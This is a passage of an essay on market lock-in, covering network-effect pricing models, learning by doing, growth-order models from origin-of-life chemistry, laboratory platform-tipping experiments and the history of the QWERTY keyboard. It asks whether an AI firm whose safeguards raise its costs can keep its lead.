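If both firms can spend money to hold the market, the outcome depends on how much each expects to earn from holding it. *Dynamic Competition with Network Externalities* (Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel, 2016) models a repeated contest of this kind. In each period both firms set a price and users choose afresh, with no switching costs and no installed base. All users have the same tastes, so one firm takes the whole market each time. Last period's winner is *focal*, which means that when users would be willing to join either firm as long as everyone else did, they all join that one. Apple had this advantage in 2012, when it took more than 2 million advance orders for the iPhone 5 in a day, before any apps used the phone's new features.

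The ten-user numbers fit this model, with a network benefit of 9 and an overhead of 3. In a single period the incumbent wins and can charge 9 − 3 = 6 above its costs. If the rival were focal, it could charge 9 + 3 = 12 above its own costs, so it would gain twice as much from being focal.

How far this matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ, the value to a firm today of 1 earned next period. It is zero for a firm that cares only about the present and close to 1 for a patient one. With two periods to go, the rival will accept a loss of up to 12δ per user to become focal, and the incumbent will accept a loss of up to 6δ per user to stay focal. The incumbent starts with an advantage of 6, so it survives if 6 + 6δ is more than 12δ, which is true whenever δ is below 1. With three periods to go, it survives only if δ is below a half, and this threshold falls towards a third as the number of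 periods grows.

Halaburda and colleagues' general rule for a long contest with a known last period is that the incumbent stays ahead if its overhead is smaller than β(1 − 2δ), where β is the network benefit. If δ is at least a half, the better platform always wins a long enough contest. The result differs for patient firms if the contest has no known end. The table applies their formulas to a network benefit of 9.

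| Discount factor | Largest overhead that survives, long contest with a known end | Largest overhead that survives, no known end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 4.5, but the rival may win |
| 0.9 | 0 | 7.2, but the rival may win |

In the last two rows, the outcome depends on how hard each firm is expected to fight. Suppose both firms expect the incumbent to win back the market at any price if it ever loses it. The rival then doesn't try selling at a loss, because it has nothing to gain. The incumbent's threat is believable because a patient firm would rather take the loss at once than put it off. But the firms could equally expect the rival to fight this hard, in which case the rival wins, even with a somewhat worse product. Neither expectation can hold if the last period is known, because no firm would take a large loss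 to win a position that is about to become worthless.

If users choose once a year, a firm that borrows at 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.9, so ordinary companies belong in the bottom row. There, an incumbent can keep its place with an overhead of more than three-quarters of its network benefit, but the model can't predict whether it will. The model also assumes that both firms have the same discount factor. An incumbent short of cash would presumably do worse against a rival with generous backers.

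When quality changes from period to period, patience hurts the firm with the overhead. Suppose the rival's advantage is equally likely to take any value between −27 and 33, averaging 3. If neither firm cares about the future, an incumbent with the overhead keeps the market until the rival is ahead by 9, and wins it back when its own product is ahead by 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula in Halaburda and colleagues implies that it loses the market when the rival is ahead by 5.5 and needs to be ahead by 12.5 to win it back. Over many periods, it leads 34% of the time instead of 43%. It expects to lose the market again before long, so it spends less on keeping or regaining it. If its average disadvantage is large enough, it can even lose the lead in a period when its product is better.

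The paper suggests that differences in taste would reduce the advantage of being focal, while installed bases and switching costs would add to the incumbent's protection. This may explain why the lead has changed more often among games consoles than among computer operating systems, since buyers start afresh with each new console but give up a good deal when they change operating system.

### Learning by doing with firms that plan ahead

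The advantages so far came from other users. Learning by doing instead lowers the seller's own costs, but it gives a firm the same reason to sell cheaply early on. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modelled two firms competing for a series of buyers with varying tastes. The firm that is ahead is more likely to win the next sale, and increasingly so as its lead grows, if the firms care either very little or a great deal about the future. Between these extremes, the leader still has lower costs, but the follower may have more to learn from the next sale and so may price more aggressively to win it.

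Their two firms differ only in experience. If the leader also has an overhead, the follower has another reason to bid for sales. Suppose a unit costs 100 to make without experience and 80 with it, and a firm gains that experience with one sale. The leader has experience but also an overhead of 10 per unit, so its unit cost is 90. The follower's is 100 now and 80 after its first sale. Buyers arrive one at a time and take the lower price, and the firms value future profit as much as present profit.

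In an example where each unit costs the incumbent 90, and the rival's first unit costs 100 and later ones 80, the incumbent wins the last buyer by charging just under 100. With two buyers left, the rival would charge as little as 90 for the first sale because it would earn 10 on the second, but the incumbent can go lower. With four or more left, the rival loses 10 on its first unit and makes 10 on each one after that, and undercutting it is no longer worthwhile for the incumbent. If the incumbent's cost were 85, it could hold out with up to six buyers left. The incumbent keeps its lead only while too few buyers remain for the rival to recover the cost of learning.

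Firms also lose know-how, such as when experienced staff leave or a production line stands idle. Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, added this loss to a model of the same kind and found that forgetting does more than cancel learning. Depending on the rates of learning and forgetting, the leader's advantage can be slight or close to total, and sometimes the same rates allow more than one outcome.

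The incumbent can lose its place sooner if firms forget what they have learned. If a firm in the example loses its experience whenever it misses a sale, an incumbent that lost one buyer would face costs of 110 for the next, and the rival would earn 30 on that buyer instead of 10. That is enough for the rival to break in with only two buyers left.

Forgetting can also make a lead permanent. Suppose firms forget a fifth of their experience each year, and costs fall by 10% with each doubling of experience up to 100 units, then stop falling. A follower that sells 5 units a year never gets beyond 25 units of experience, because at that level it forgets as much as it learns. A leader that sells 95 a year stays well above 100. Before any overhead, the leader's costs are 81 for every 100 of the follower's, so it could carry an overhead of about 23% indefinitely and still match the follower. Without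 forgetting, the follower would reach 100 units after twenty years and the leader would lose this advantage.

The leader must keep outselling the follower to retain this protection. If the two sell equal amounts from now on, a lead of 1,000 units shrinks to about 330 in five years and about 110 in ten.

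## Growth models: when the first beats the fittest

Whether a leader keeps outselling its follower depends on how growth responds to size. A firm that reinvests its profits may grow at the same percentage rate at any size, or its size may help it grow faster. Chemists and biologists who study the origin of life use a compact model to ask the same question about molecules that copy themselves.

### One growth law, three outcomes

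The growth law is

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the quantity of a molecule, or the size of a firm, and k measures how efficiently it turns its present size into growth. The exponent p sets how growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1). If p is 1, this rate is the same at every size, as with compound interest. Larger competitors grow at a higher percentage rate if p is above 1 and at a lower one if p is below 1. In *The monetary growth order* (2012), the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry apply the law to savings. An account of €1 million would grow at about twice the percentage rate of an account of €1,000 if p were 1.1, and at about half the rate if p were 0.9.

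Now suppose two competitors share a limited total, such as a market of fixed size. Let x₁ and x₂ be their shares, which add up to 1. Then

dx₁/dt = k₁·x₁^p − x₁φ, where φ = k₁·x₁^p + k₂·x₂^p

and the same holds for the second competitor with the numbers swapped. The term φ is the average growth rate, which the model subtracts from both so that the total stays constant. A competitor's share rises only if its own percentage growth rate is above the other's. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, work out who survives by adding a tiny amount of one competitor to a market that the other fills.

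If p is below 1, the tiny newcomer always grows, because its percentage growth rate is higher the smaller it is. Neither competitor can eliminate the other, and the shares settle where the two growth rates are equal, at a ratio of (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−p)). If the incumbent's value overhead makes its k 10% lower than the leaner rival's, the incumbent ends up with 45% of the market when p is 0.5 and 26% when p is 0.9, whatever its head start.

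If p is exactly 1, the competitor with the higher k eventually takes everything, which is survival of the fittest. A head start only delays this, though the delay can be long. If the rival would double every year in an unlimited market, and the incumbent's k is 10% lower, the ratio of the incumbent's size to the rival's halves every ten years. The rival would therefore need about a century to catch up with an incumbent that starts a thousand times larger.

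If p is above 1, the newcomer's percentage growth rate approaches zero as its size approaches zero. So it can't get started even if its k is higher, and whichever competitor fills the market keeps it. Kamimura and Kaneko call this "survival of the first". At p = 2, the competitor with the larger product of efficiency and starting size wins.

### Hypercycles and the evidence from chemistry

Interest in the third case comes partly from research on the genetic code. To explain how competing self-copying molecules came to cooperate, and how one code became fixed, Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the *hypercycle*, a ring of molecules in which each helps the next to copy itself. A new copy requires two molecules to meet, so doubling the quantity of both quadruples the number of meetings, which makes p equal to 2. Vito Volterra had made a similar point about animals in 1938, since males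 and females have to meet to reproduce.

At p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes three, and the population in the equation becomes infinite after a year. In practice the food runs out first, but by then one ring is common and a better one that starts later can't spread. Eigen and Schuster called this "once-and-forever selection", and von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry compare it to the increasing returns in Arthur's economics.

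Most of the laboratory evidence, however, is for p below 1. In 1986 von Kiedrowski made a piece of DNA six bases long that sped up its own formation from two shorter pieces. Its growth rate rose with the square root of its concentration, so p was one half. Independent systems followed the same law, and *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) reports that one half is still the value chemists find most often in molecules that copy themselves without enzymes. A new copy tends to stick to the original, and neither can make another copy until they separate. As copies accumulate, a larger share of them are stuck together.

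Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, show that this coexistence depends on each kind of molecule blocking itself more than it blocks the others. If different kinds stick together as readily as identical ones, the faster copier wins. Similarly, if two gyms are each crowded only by their own members, the worse gym keeps some members because it has more room. If both gyms depend on one congested road, the traffic puts off members of both equally, and the smaller gym has no such advantage.

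The evidence for p above 1 is thinner. Eigen, judging his own theory in a recorded interview, claimed that measurements of a virus's RNA, which multiplies with the help of an enzyme that copies nothing else, had proved hyperbolic growth, with p = 2. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two molecules that each need the other to copy themselves, so p should be 2. Growth was faster than exponential when the reactions were slow. When they were fast, the molecules formed a crowded clump that could grow only at its edge, which lowered p to a half on a flat surface and two thirds in three dimensions.

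The mechanism alone therefore doesn't determine p. A firm with strong network effects might still have a p below 1 if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, holds larger firms back more. Chemistry can show what follows from each value of p, but estimating p for a market requires data on firms.

### How large a lead has to be

Suppose the overhead cuts the incumbent's k by a fraction o, so that its k is (1 − o) times the rival's. The incumbent grows faster than the rival if (1 − o)·x₁^(p−1) is greater than x₂^(p−1). Rearranged, this is

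(x₁/x₂)^(p−1) > 1/(1 − o)

The left side is the size ratio raised to the power p − 1. When p is 1, it equals 1 for any ratio, so no lead is large enough for the incumbent to outgrow the rival. When p is above 1, the table gives the size ratio at which the two grow equally fast, and the incumbent needs a larger one.

| Overhead | p = 1.1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
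| 10% | 2.9 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 18 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 4 | 2 |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any market. At p = 1.5, an incumbent a quarter larger than its rival can carry an overhead of 10%. At p = 1.1, it has to be about three times as large, and at p = 1.01, about 38,000 times as large. Small differences in p near 1 therefore matter more than almost any difference in size. They are also hard to detect, because at p = 1.1 a firm twice the size of an otherwise identical one grows only 7% faster, for instance at 10.7% a year instead of 10%.

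The overhead in the table is a cut in growth, which can be much larger than the cost increase that causes it. Suppose a firm charges 100, spends 80 and reinvests the remaining 20 to grow. If safeguards raise its costs by 10%, to 88, it has only 12 to reinvest and its growth falls by 40%. At p = 1.5, it then needs to be 2.8 times its rival's size to stay ahead, compared with 1.23 times if its growth had fallen by only 10%. At p = 1.1, it needs to be about 165 times its rival's size. An incumbent that can raise its price, or that funds its growth with outside money, would lose less growth.

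The assumption that p is the same at every size is also strong. If size stops helping beyond some point, p falls to 1 there. The incumbent then loses share to any lower-cost rival that also reaches that point, as in Arthur's model when returns level off.

The two competitors needn't have the same p either. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* shows by calculation that a competitor with p below 1 can eliminate one with p equal to 1, and that the reverse is impossible. As the competitor with p below 1 shrinks, its percentage growth rate rises without limit, so at some point it matches the other's. Suppose the incumbent has a p of one half and the rival a p of 1, and the incumbent would grow 10% more slowly than the rival if it filled the whole market. The incumbent then keeps 81% of the market permanently. An incumbent like this, which survives without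 any advantage from size, might be a firm whose keenest customers are easy to win back whenever it loses them.

### When the same force removes the incumbent

A value of p above 1 protects whichever competitor is past the threshold and speeds up the removal of the other. The next table follows an incumbent with a 10% overhead. It assumes that, at either value of p, a rival holding the whole market would double every year if the total were not limited.

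| Incumbent's starting share | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Falls to 1% after 66 years | Falls to 1% after 14 years |
| 60% | Falls to 1% after 72 years | Rival falls to 1% after 11 years |

At p = 2, an incumbent needs a threshold share of about 53% to keep its place. The higher p gives an incumbent with 60% a permanent lead, but one with 50% loses its place about five times sooner than at p = 1. An incumbent that expects to fall below the threshold is therefore better off in a market where size gives no advantage.

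If p rises, the timing can determine who wins. Suppose the incumbent starts twice the size of its rival while p is 1, with the same 10% overhead. Its lead shrinks to 1.41 to one after five years and disappears after ten. If p rises to 2 within about eight and a half years, the incumbent's lead is still above the threshold of 1.11 and it takes the whole market. If p rises later, the rival does. AI research that speeds itself up could cause such a rise. Before then, an overhead does more harm than the slow loss of market share suggests, because it may leave the incumbent with too small a lead when p rises.

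### Random mistakes and long waits

If p is above 1, a rival that starts small cannot grow in these models unless enough buyers try it at once, by mistake or out of curiosity, to tip the market. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied mistakes that are rare but never stop, and found that they rule out most of the outcomes that would otherwise be stable. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, surveys this work, including a model that Young published in 1993.

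One of Sandholm's examples is a game in which people meet in random pairs and each uses system A or system B. The table shows what each person gets.

| | Other person uses A | Other person uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses A | 5 | 0 |
| Uses B | 4 | 2 |

Everyone is better off if all use A, which then pays 5, than if all use B, which then pays 2. But B is the safer choice, or what economists call *risk-dominant*. Someone who thinks the other person equally likely to use either system expects 3 from B and 2.5 from A. A pays more than B only when more than two thirds of people use it.

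Suppose a group of twelve all use A, and in each period everyone has a 10% chance of using the wrong system by mistake. Afterwards they all choose whatever is best given what the others just did. The group moves to B only if at least five make a mistake in the same period, which happens about once in 230 periods. Moving back takes at least nine mistakes at once, which happens about once in six million periods. In the long run, wherever it started, the group uses B in all but about one period in 26,000, although B's payoff is less than half of A's.

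A larger group may never reach this long run. Sandholm calculated that 200 people, each with the same 10% chance of a mistake, would wait about 6.6 billion billion periods for more than a third of them to make one at once. If a period lasts a second, that is 200 billion years. He and Ady Pauzner also found that if the population grows even very slowly and mistakes are rare enough, the first convention is likely to last for ever. Sandholm concludes that in most large populations the practical forecast is that people will keep doing whatever they did first.

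The earlier example of ten users, with a network benefit of 9 and an overhead of 3, fits this model. If the population is larger and the same benefit depends on the share of people who use the same system, users stay with the incumbent as long as more than two thirds of the others do. The rival, which has no such overhead, is both the better and the safer choice for them, so random mistakes eventually lead the population to switch to it. With 200 users, however, the wait for that switch is the same 200 billion years.

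This depends on people making mistakes independently. A long outage at the incumbent could send a third of its users to the rival in one afternoon, and such a shared shock is a much more plausible threat than 67 separate mistakes.

The wait also depends on whom people deal with. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines the outcome in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but has less influence when people deal with only a few neighbours. Sandholm gives the example of twelve people in a circle, each of whom deals only with the person on either side. Two neighbours try the safer system by mistake in the same period. The people next to them now have one neighbour on each system, so they switch too, and five periods later all twelve have changed. Two such mistakes would also be enough to start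 the change in a circle of a million people.

An incumbent with an overhead is vulnerable on the circle. Suppose each neighbour on the same system is worth 4.5, which keeps the total network benefit at 9. A user with one neighbour on each system gets 11.5 from the incumbent and 14.5 from the rival. The network benefits are equal, so the user would choose the rival even if the overhead were tiny. An incumbent therefore gets much less protection from having many users if they mostly deal with a few close contacts, as people do on a chat app.

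Multi-homing changes which system spreads. In a variant that Sandholm adapts from Goyal and Janssen, a person can use both systems at a small cost. In the game above, someone with one neighbour on A and one on B will do so if the cost is below 0.5. The neighbour on B can then move to A without losing contact with that person, and A spreads around the circle instead of B. This would help an incumbent that is better for users than the rival once everyone has joined, but a poor choice for anyone using it alone. If the incumbent's overhead makes it worse even when everyone has joined, low-cost multi-homing helps the rival.

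## Laboratory experiments on inferior options with a head start

The models so far assume that people look only at today's payoffs, reason perfectly about everyone else, or make mistakes at a fixed rate. Laboratory experiments put real people in the same position, playing for money, and record what they do. Economists disagree about whether the winning product was worse in historical cases such as the QWERTY keyboard, but in an experiment the researcher decides which option is worse, by how much, and how long its head start lasts. The researcher can also run the same market again with other people.

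### Sixty markets

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) set up markets of four people, two of one type and two of another, who can be thought of as buyers and sellers. In every period, each person chose a platform and paid its access fee. People earned more when more of the other type were on their platform, and less when the other person of their own type was there too. Each market lasted fifteen periods. For the first five, only one of the two platforms was open, usually the worse one. After that, everyone could choose either.

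Heggedal and Helland (2014) reprint the two versions of the payoffs in *Platform Selection in the Lab*. The table shows what one person earns per period after paying the fee.

| Who else is on the same platform | Version 1, better platform (fee 2) | Version 1, worse platform (fee 5) | Version 2, better platform (fee 3) | Version 2, worse platform (fee 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
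| One person of the other type | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Both people of the other type only | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When everyone uses the same platform, the worse platform's payoff is 22% lower than the better one's in version 1 and 11% lower in version 2. In theory, the worse platform could keep its place in both versions. If all four participants are on it in version 1, anyone who moves alone drops from 7 to 1, although each would gain 2 if all four moved together. The ten users in the earlier example face the same trap.

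In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, all 60 markets tipped to one platform, and it was never the worse one. According to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, the better platform gained users more slowly when it arrived second with the higher fee, but it still had 90% of the market after four periods. When the better platform came first, the newcomer took some of its users for two periods and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of a QWERTY outcome lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also argues that the theory should probably be abandoned, except perhaps for languages, where switching is truly difficult.

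The 60 markets are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the 80 participants played three markets each, and someone who had seen the better platform win once had good reason to expect it to win again. In some of the markets the better platform had the head start, so those markets couldn't have shown an inferior platform keeping an early lead.

The payoffs also made leaving fairly safe, so even a participant who had read no economics could reasonably have tried it. If a participant expects the other three to end up together on one platform, choosing the better platform is worthwhile when the chance that they pick it is at least 43% in version 1 or 50% in version 2. In version 1, a participant who is wrong for one period loses 6, while one who gets everyone to move with ten periods left gains 2 in each of the nine that follow.

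Bozzo (2009), in a blog post on the experiment, objected that it doesn't test Arthur's theory, because only the current period's choices counted and the same four people chose every time. He is right, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning by doing or about a lead built up by chance. Under the payoffs in the table, everyone staying on the worse platform is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by leaving alone. Bozzo is therefore wrong that the game has a single equilibrium, which would have made the result trivial. The experiment is a fair test of the Katz and Shapiro kind of lock-in, in which people stay with the incumbent because they expect others to.

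### When two platforms survive

Many markets, such as credit cards and online dating, have several platforms. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, looked for the conditions that allow this. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012), they had groups of four or eight play four markets of fifteen periods each, with payoffs that they expected to make half the markets tip to one platform and leave half divided. Nearly all the markets tipped, even when the two platforms were identical.

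They then made each platform pay more to one type of participant. Both platforms survived only when these differences were substantially larger than the difference in overall quality. When the platforms differed mainly in quality, the more efficient one won the market every time. Arthur's model led to the same condition once returns levelled off, with an incumbent keeping the customers whose preference for it was larger than its overhead. An incumbent whose safeguards appeal strongly to hospitals and banks, for instance, could keep those customers while losing everyone else.

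Hossain and Morgan's later paper *When Do Markets Tip?* tries to explain such results with a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead about what others will do. The model predicts that one platform will dominate if people can use only one and the platforms differ in quality. If people can use both, everyone may join one platform while some also keep the other as a backup.

### One payoff that nobody should earn for long

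Heggedal and Helland repeated the original experiment in Norway with 108 business students, using Hossain and Morgan's software and instructions. With the original payoffs, they got the same result. They then raised one payoff in each version, the amount a person earns on the worse platform when both people of the other type are there and nobody else of their own type is. It went from 8 to 19 in version 1 and from 9 to 20 in version 2.

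A seller in that position has two buyers and no competing seller. This shouldn't last, because the other seller is alone on the better platform, earns almost nothing, and would gain by coming over. Staying was already the best choice for the seller with two buyers before the increase, so the change doesn't alter anyone's best reply to any particular set of choices by the others, and standard theory predicts that it will have no effect.

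The effect was very large. The next table averages Heggedal and Helland's figures for the last market of each session, counting only the ten periods in which people could choose.

| Version and platform with the head start | Better platform's share, original payoffs | Better platform's share, one payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, worse platform first | 93% | 24% |
| Version 1, better platform first | 99% | 51% |
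| Version 2, worse platform first | 98% | 33% |

The right-hand column does not show lock-in, and Heggedal and Helland do not interpret it that way. The markets with the raised payoff never settled. In the last market, 27% of participants changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs, and all four participants were almost never on the worse platform together. An incumbent in such a market keeps many users, but users often switch in and out.

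Raising the one payoff also made the worse platform more attractive to a participant who has no idea what the others will do and assumes each is equally likely to choose either platform. In version 1, this participant expects about 5.4 from the better platform and 3.9 from the worse one under the original payoffs. The raised payoff lifts the second figure to about 5.3, so the two become nearly equal. In version 2, it puts the worse platform ahead. First choices followed this pattern. With the raised payoff, the share of people who started on the better platform fell from 75% to 55% in version 1 and from 69% to 45% in version 2.

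Later choices fit a simple kind of learning, in which people repeat whatever has paid them well. Someone who has once earned 19 as the only seller keeps trying to earn it again. Heggedal and Helland also tested whether the better platform failed only when it was the riskier choice, as it was in version 2 but not in version 1. It did just as badly in both. They report that the one treatment of Hossain and colleagues in which the better platform was the riskier choice also broke the usual pattern, with the better platform's share only about 50 to 60%.

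The head start also mattered, contrary to Hossain and Morgan. With other influences held constant, people were 9 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform under the original payoffs if the worse one had come first, and 11 points less likely under the raised payoffs. The first estimate is less certain, and both come from a few dozen small markets in which the same people met repeatedly in different groups. Still, an effect of about ten points is far from enough to decide the market.

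If these results carry over to real markets, the profits available on a platform matter more than its age. Heggedal and Helland interpret the raised payoff as a high rent, meaning a profit that competition would normally remove. A software company that expects to be the only supplier of some tool on the older system has a reason to stay there, which gives customers a reason to stay too. An incumbent with higher costs might therefore keep part of its market by letting its partners earn large profits, though this would reduce its own.

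### Habit, and the problem of going first

The laboratory experiments may also have produced good results because they leave out habit. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that people who reject lock-in neglect *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it is the existing one. On this view, whoever reaches the customer first is very hard to displace, regardless of quality, until a new kind of business makes the old one irrelevant. The paper's evidence is a set of market leaders it considers inferior, but which products really were worse is disputed.

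The criticism of the experiments has some merit, however. Hossain and Morgan's participants had to choose a platform in each period, so staying took as much effort as leaving, whereas a subscription renews if the customer does nothing. There is some sign of habit even in the laboratory, because Heggedal and Helland found that participants facing the raised payoffs tended to repeat their last choice more than their earnings would explain.

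People may also hesitate because they don't know what others want. In the experiments above, all participants saw the same payoffs. Farrell and Saloner's theory predicts trouble when preferences are private, and *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) tested this in 1,913 games between pairs of students. Each student privately drew a number between 0 and 10, which was the new platform's value to them. If both stayed on the old platform, each got 7. If both moved, each got their own number plus 2. If only one moved, the student left behind got 5 and the one who moved got their number, or half of it in a second treatment. Each student could move immediately and permanently, or wait to see what the other did.

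Among students for whom theory recommends waiting and then copying the partner, about nine in ten did copy, whether the partner had moved or stayed. Students were less willing to lead. If a student draws 8 and moving alone pays 8, moving first is the right choice whatever the partner does, and 92% of students with numbers above 7 moved first in this case. If moving alone pays only 4, moving first is still slightly better on average, but only 71% of students with such high numbers did it.

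In that second case, a student with an 8 who moves first gets 10 if the partner follows, which in theory happens 70% of the time, and 4 otherwise, for an average of 8.2. A student who waits gets 10 if the partner moves first, which happens 27% of the time, and 7 otherwise, for an average of 7.8. The difference is small, and many students evidently preferred the certain 7. The risk of leaving therefore gave the incumbent some protection, even though nearly everyone would have followed.

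Communication reduced this protection. In one session of 20 students, each could first send a message saying which platform they would choose, and pairs who both preferred the new platform nearly always moved to it. Heggedal and colleagues found that subsidies lowered total earnings, whether they insured people against a failed move or paid pairs to move together. A rival that cares only about winning, not about everyone's earnings, might still find such payments worthwhile.

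People seem to coordinate more easily in platform games than in other coordination games, where, as Heggedal and Helland note, they often fail to reach the outcome that is best for all. In a classic 1990 experiment by the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, each person chose a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest number chosen in the group. Each person earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a person who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. When people played in pairs and kept the same partner, most pairs reached 7. One cautious person is enough to spoil the result in that game. Real networks should be less fragile, because a platform that nine-tenths of people use is still worth nearly as much as one that everybody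 uses.

### Songs with a false lead

The largest experiments on early popularity used music. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between them came from chance and from people's influence on one another.

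Downloads by people who chose alone served as the measure of quality. The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th by quality came first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs were more popular in these worlds than when people chose alone, and results were harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of downloads.

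In a 2008 experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity ranking partway through, showing the most popular song as the least popular and so on, and then let the counts grow normally. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People in the worlds with false rankings downloaded less music overall.

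A song's lead differs from a network effect because nobody enjoys a song more when strangers have downloaded it. The download count can only draw attention to the song or suggest that it is good. Early popularity still decided the order among songs of similar quality, even though free listening and unlimited downloads make it hard for a leader to keep its place. For a product with higher costs, this suggests that a head start can hide a small disadvantage from people who rely on rankings, but that people will eventually notice a rival that is plainly better.

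### From four students to a market

The head start in the platform experiments lasted a third of the market's life, but that was less than ten minutes. In that time users stored no files, learned no skills and signed no contracts, and the platforms' costs didn't fall with use. In version 1, moving together gains each person 2 in each of the remaining ten periods, or 20 in total. If leaving had cost each person a one-off 25, all four would have stayed on the worse platform and been right to. The experiments are therefore evidence that expectations don't give an incumbent lasting protection, but they don't test switching costs or learning by doing.

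Letting participants see the payoffs probably biased the results against the incumbent. Every participant knew exactly how much better the rival was and knew that the others could see it too. This is close to complete information, and Farrell and Saloner showed that an industry with complete information and identical preferences can't get trapped. A company choosing an AI system sees the prices but has to guess at quality, and it doesn't know what other companies have concluded. An overhead that raises the price is about as visible as an access fee in the laboratory. An overhead that makes answers slightly worse is harder to see, so a lead should protect a system with that flaw for longer.

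The effect of group size is harder to judge. Four people can test each other's intentions within a few periods, which would be impossible for four million. But large markets also have news coverage, advertising, and owners who can pay the first users to move, all of which were missing from the laboratory. Because the platforms in these experiments had no owners, no rival could lose money to gain users and no incumbent could cut its fee in reply.

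## The historical record: the QWERTY keyboard

In their experiment, named after the QWERTY keyboard, Hossain and Morgan decided how much worse one platform would be. Economists disagree about how much worse QWERTY itself is than its alternatives. QWERTY is about 150 years old. Its best-known rival is the Simplified Keyboard, which August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and his colleague W. L. Dealey patented in 1936. It puts the most common letters in the middle row, where the fingers rest. Apple once advertised it as 20–40% faster. If Apple was right, typists have typed much more slowly than they could have for most of a century, but tests since the 1950s suggest the Simplified Keyboard is at most a few percent faster.

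### Typists and machines

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the keyboard economists' standard example of lock-in. His story begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Each key swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see it. If a bar stuck there, every later keystroke hammered the same letter onto the page, and the typist found out only by lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys, starting from alphabetical order, to make the bars clash less often. In 1873 his partner James Densmore persuaded the gunmaker Remington to manufacture the machine, and Remington's mechanics finished the layout. (Quartz's *The QWERTY keyboard was invented by a 19th century hustler* mentions Japanese researchers who give telegraph operators more of the credit.)

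The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars couldn't jam in the same way. Some of them used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, where the fingers rest, held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

People began to learn touch typing in the late 1880s, and from the start the method used Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most offices had, so each new QWERTY typist made the machines slightly more worth buying, and each new machine made the layout slightly more worth learning. David treats this as a case of Arthur's model, in which typists choose a layout in random order. He adds that Remington's small lead may have been enough for QWERTY to win because people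 expected the lead to grow.

Meanwhile, it became cheap for manufacturers to fit any layout but more expensive for typists to switch, because touch typists had to retrain. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David concluded that competition had pushed the industry too early into "the wrong system".

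A letter that Galbraith and Kay (2025, *Hidden in Plain Sight*) found among Densmore's papers shows how easy it once was to change layouts. Densmore wrote it in November 1872 on a machine with newly rearranged keys. It was only his second letter on the new layout, and by the end he felt quite familiar with the keys. By the 1950s, skilled typists needed more than 100 hours to switch.

In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason magazine, Liebowitz and Margolis dispute David's account of the early market. They point out that most early buyers were offices with no typists yet, and that manufacturers still ran placement services for typists in 1923, so a maker with a better keyboard could have supplied the machine and the typist together. Typing contests were also common. One popular history emphasizes a contest in Cincinnati in 1888, when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist,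 won on a Remington. But in February 1889 the *New York Times* reported that Thomas Osborne had typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and that a colleague had typed 129 blindfolded.

The Caligraph's makers staged that demonstration, so the speeds may be flattering. The contests show that the rivals had a real chance, but not which layout was better, because each contest tested a typist, a machine and a layout at once.

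### The Navy's fourteen typists

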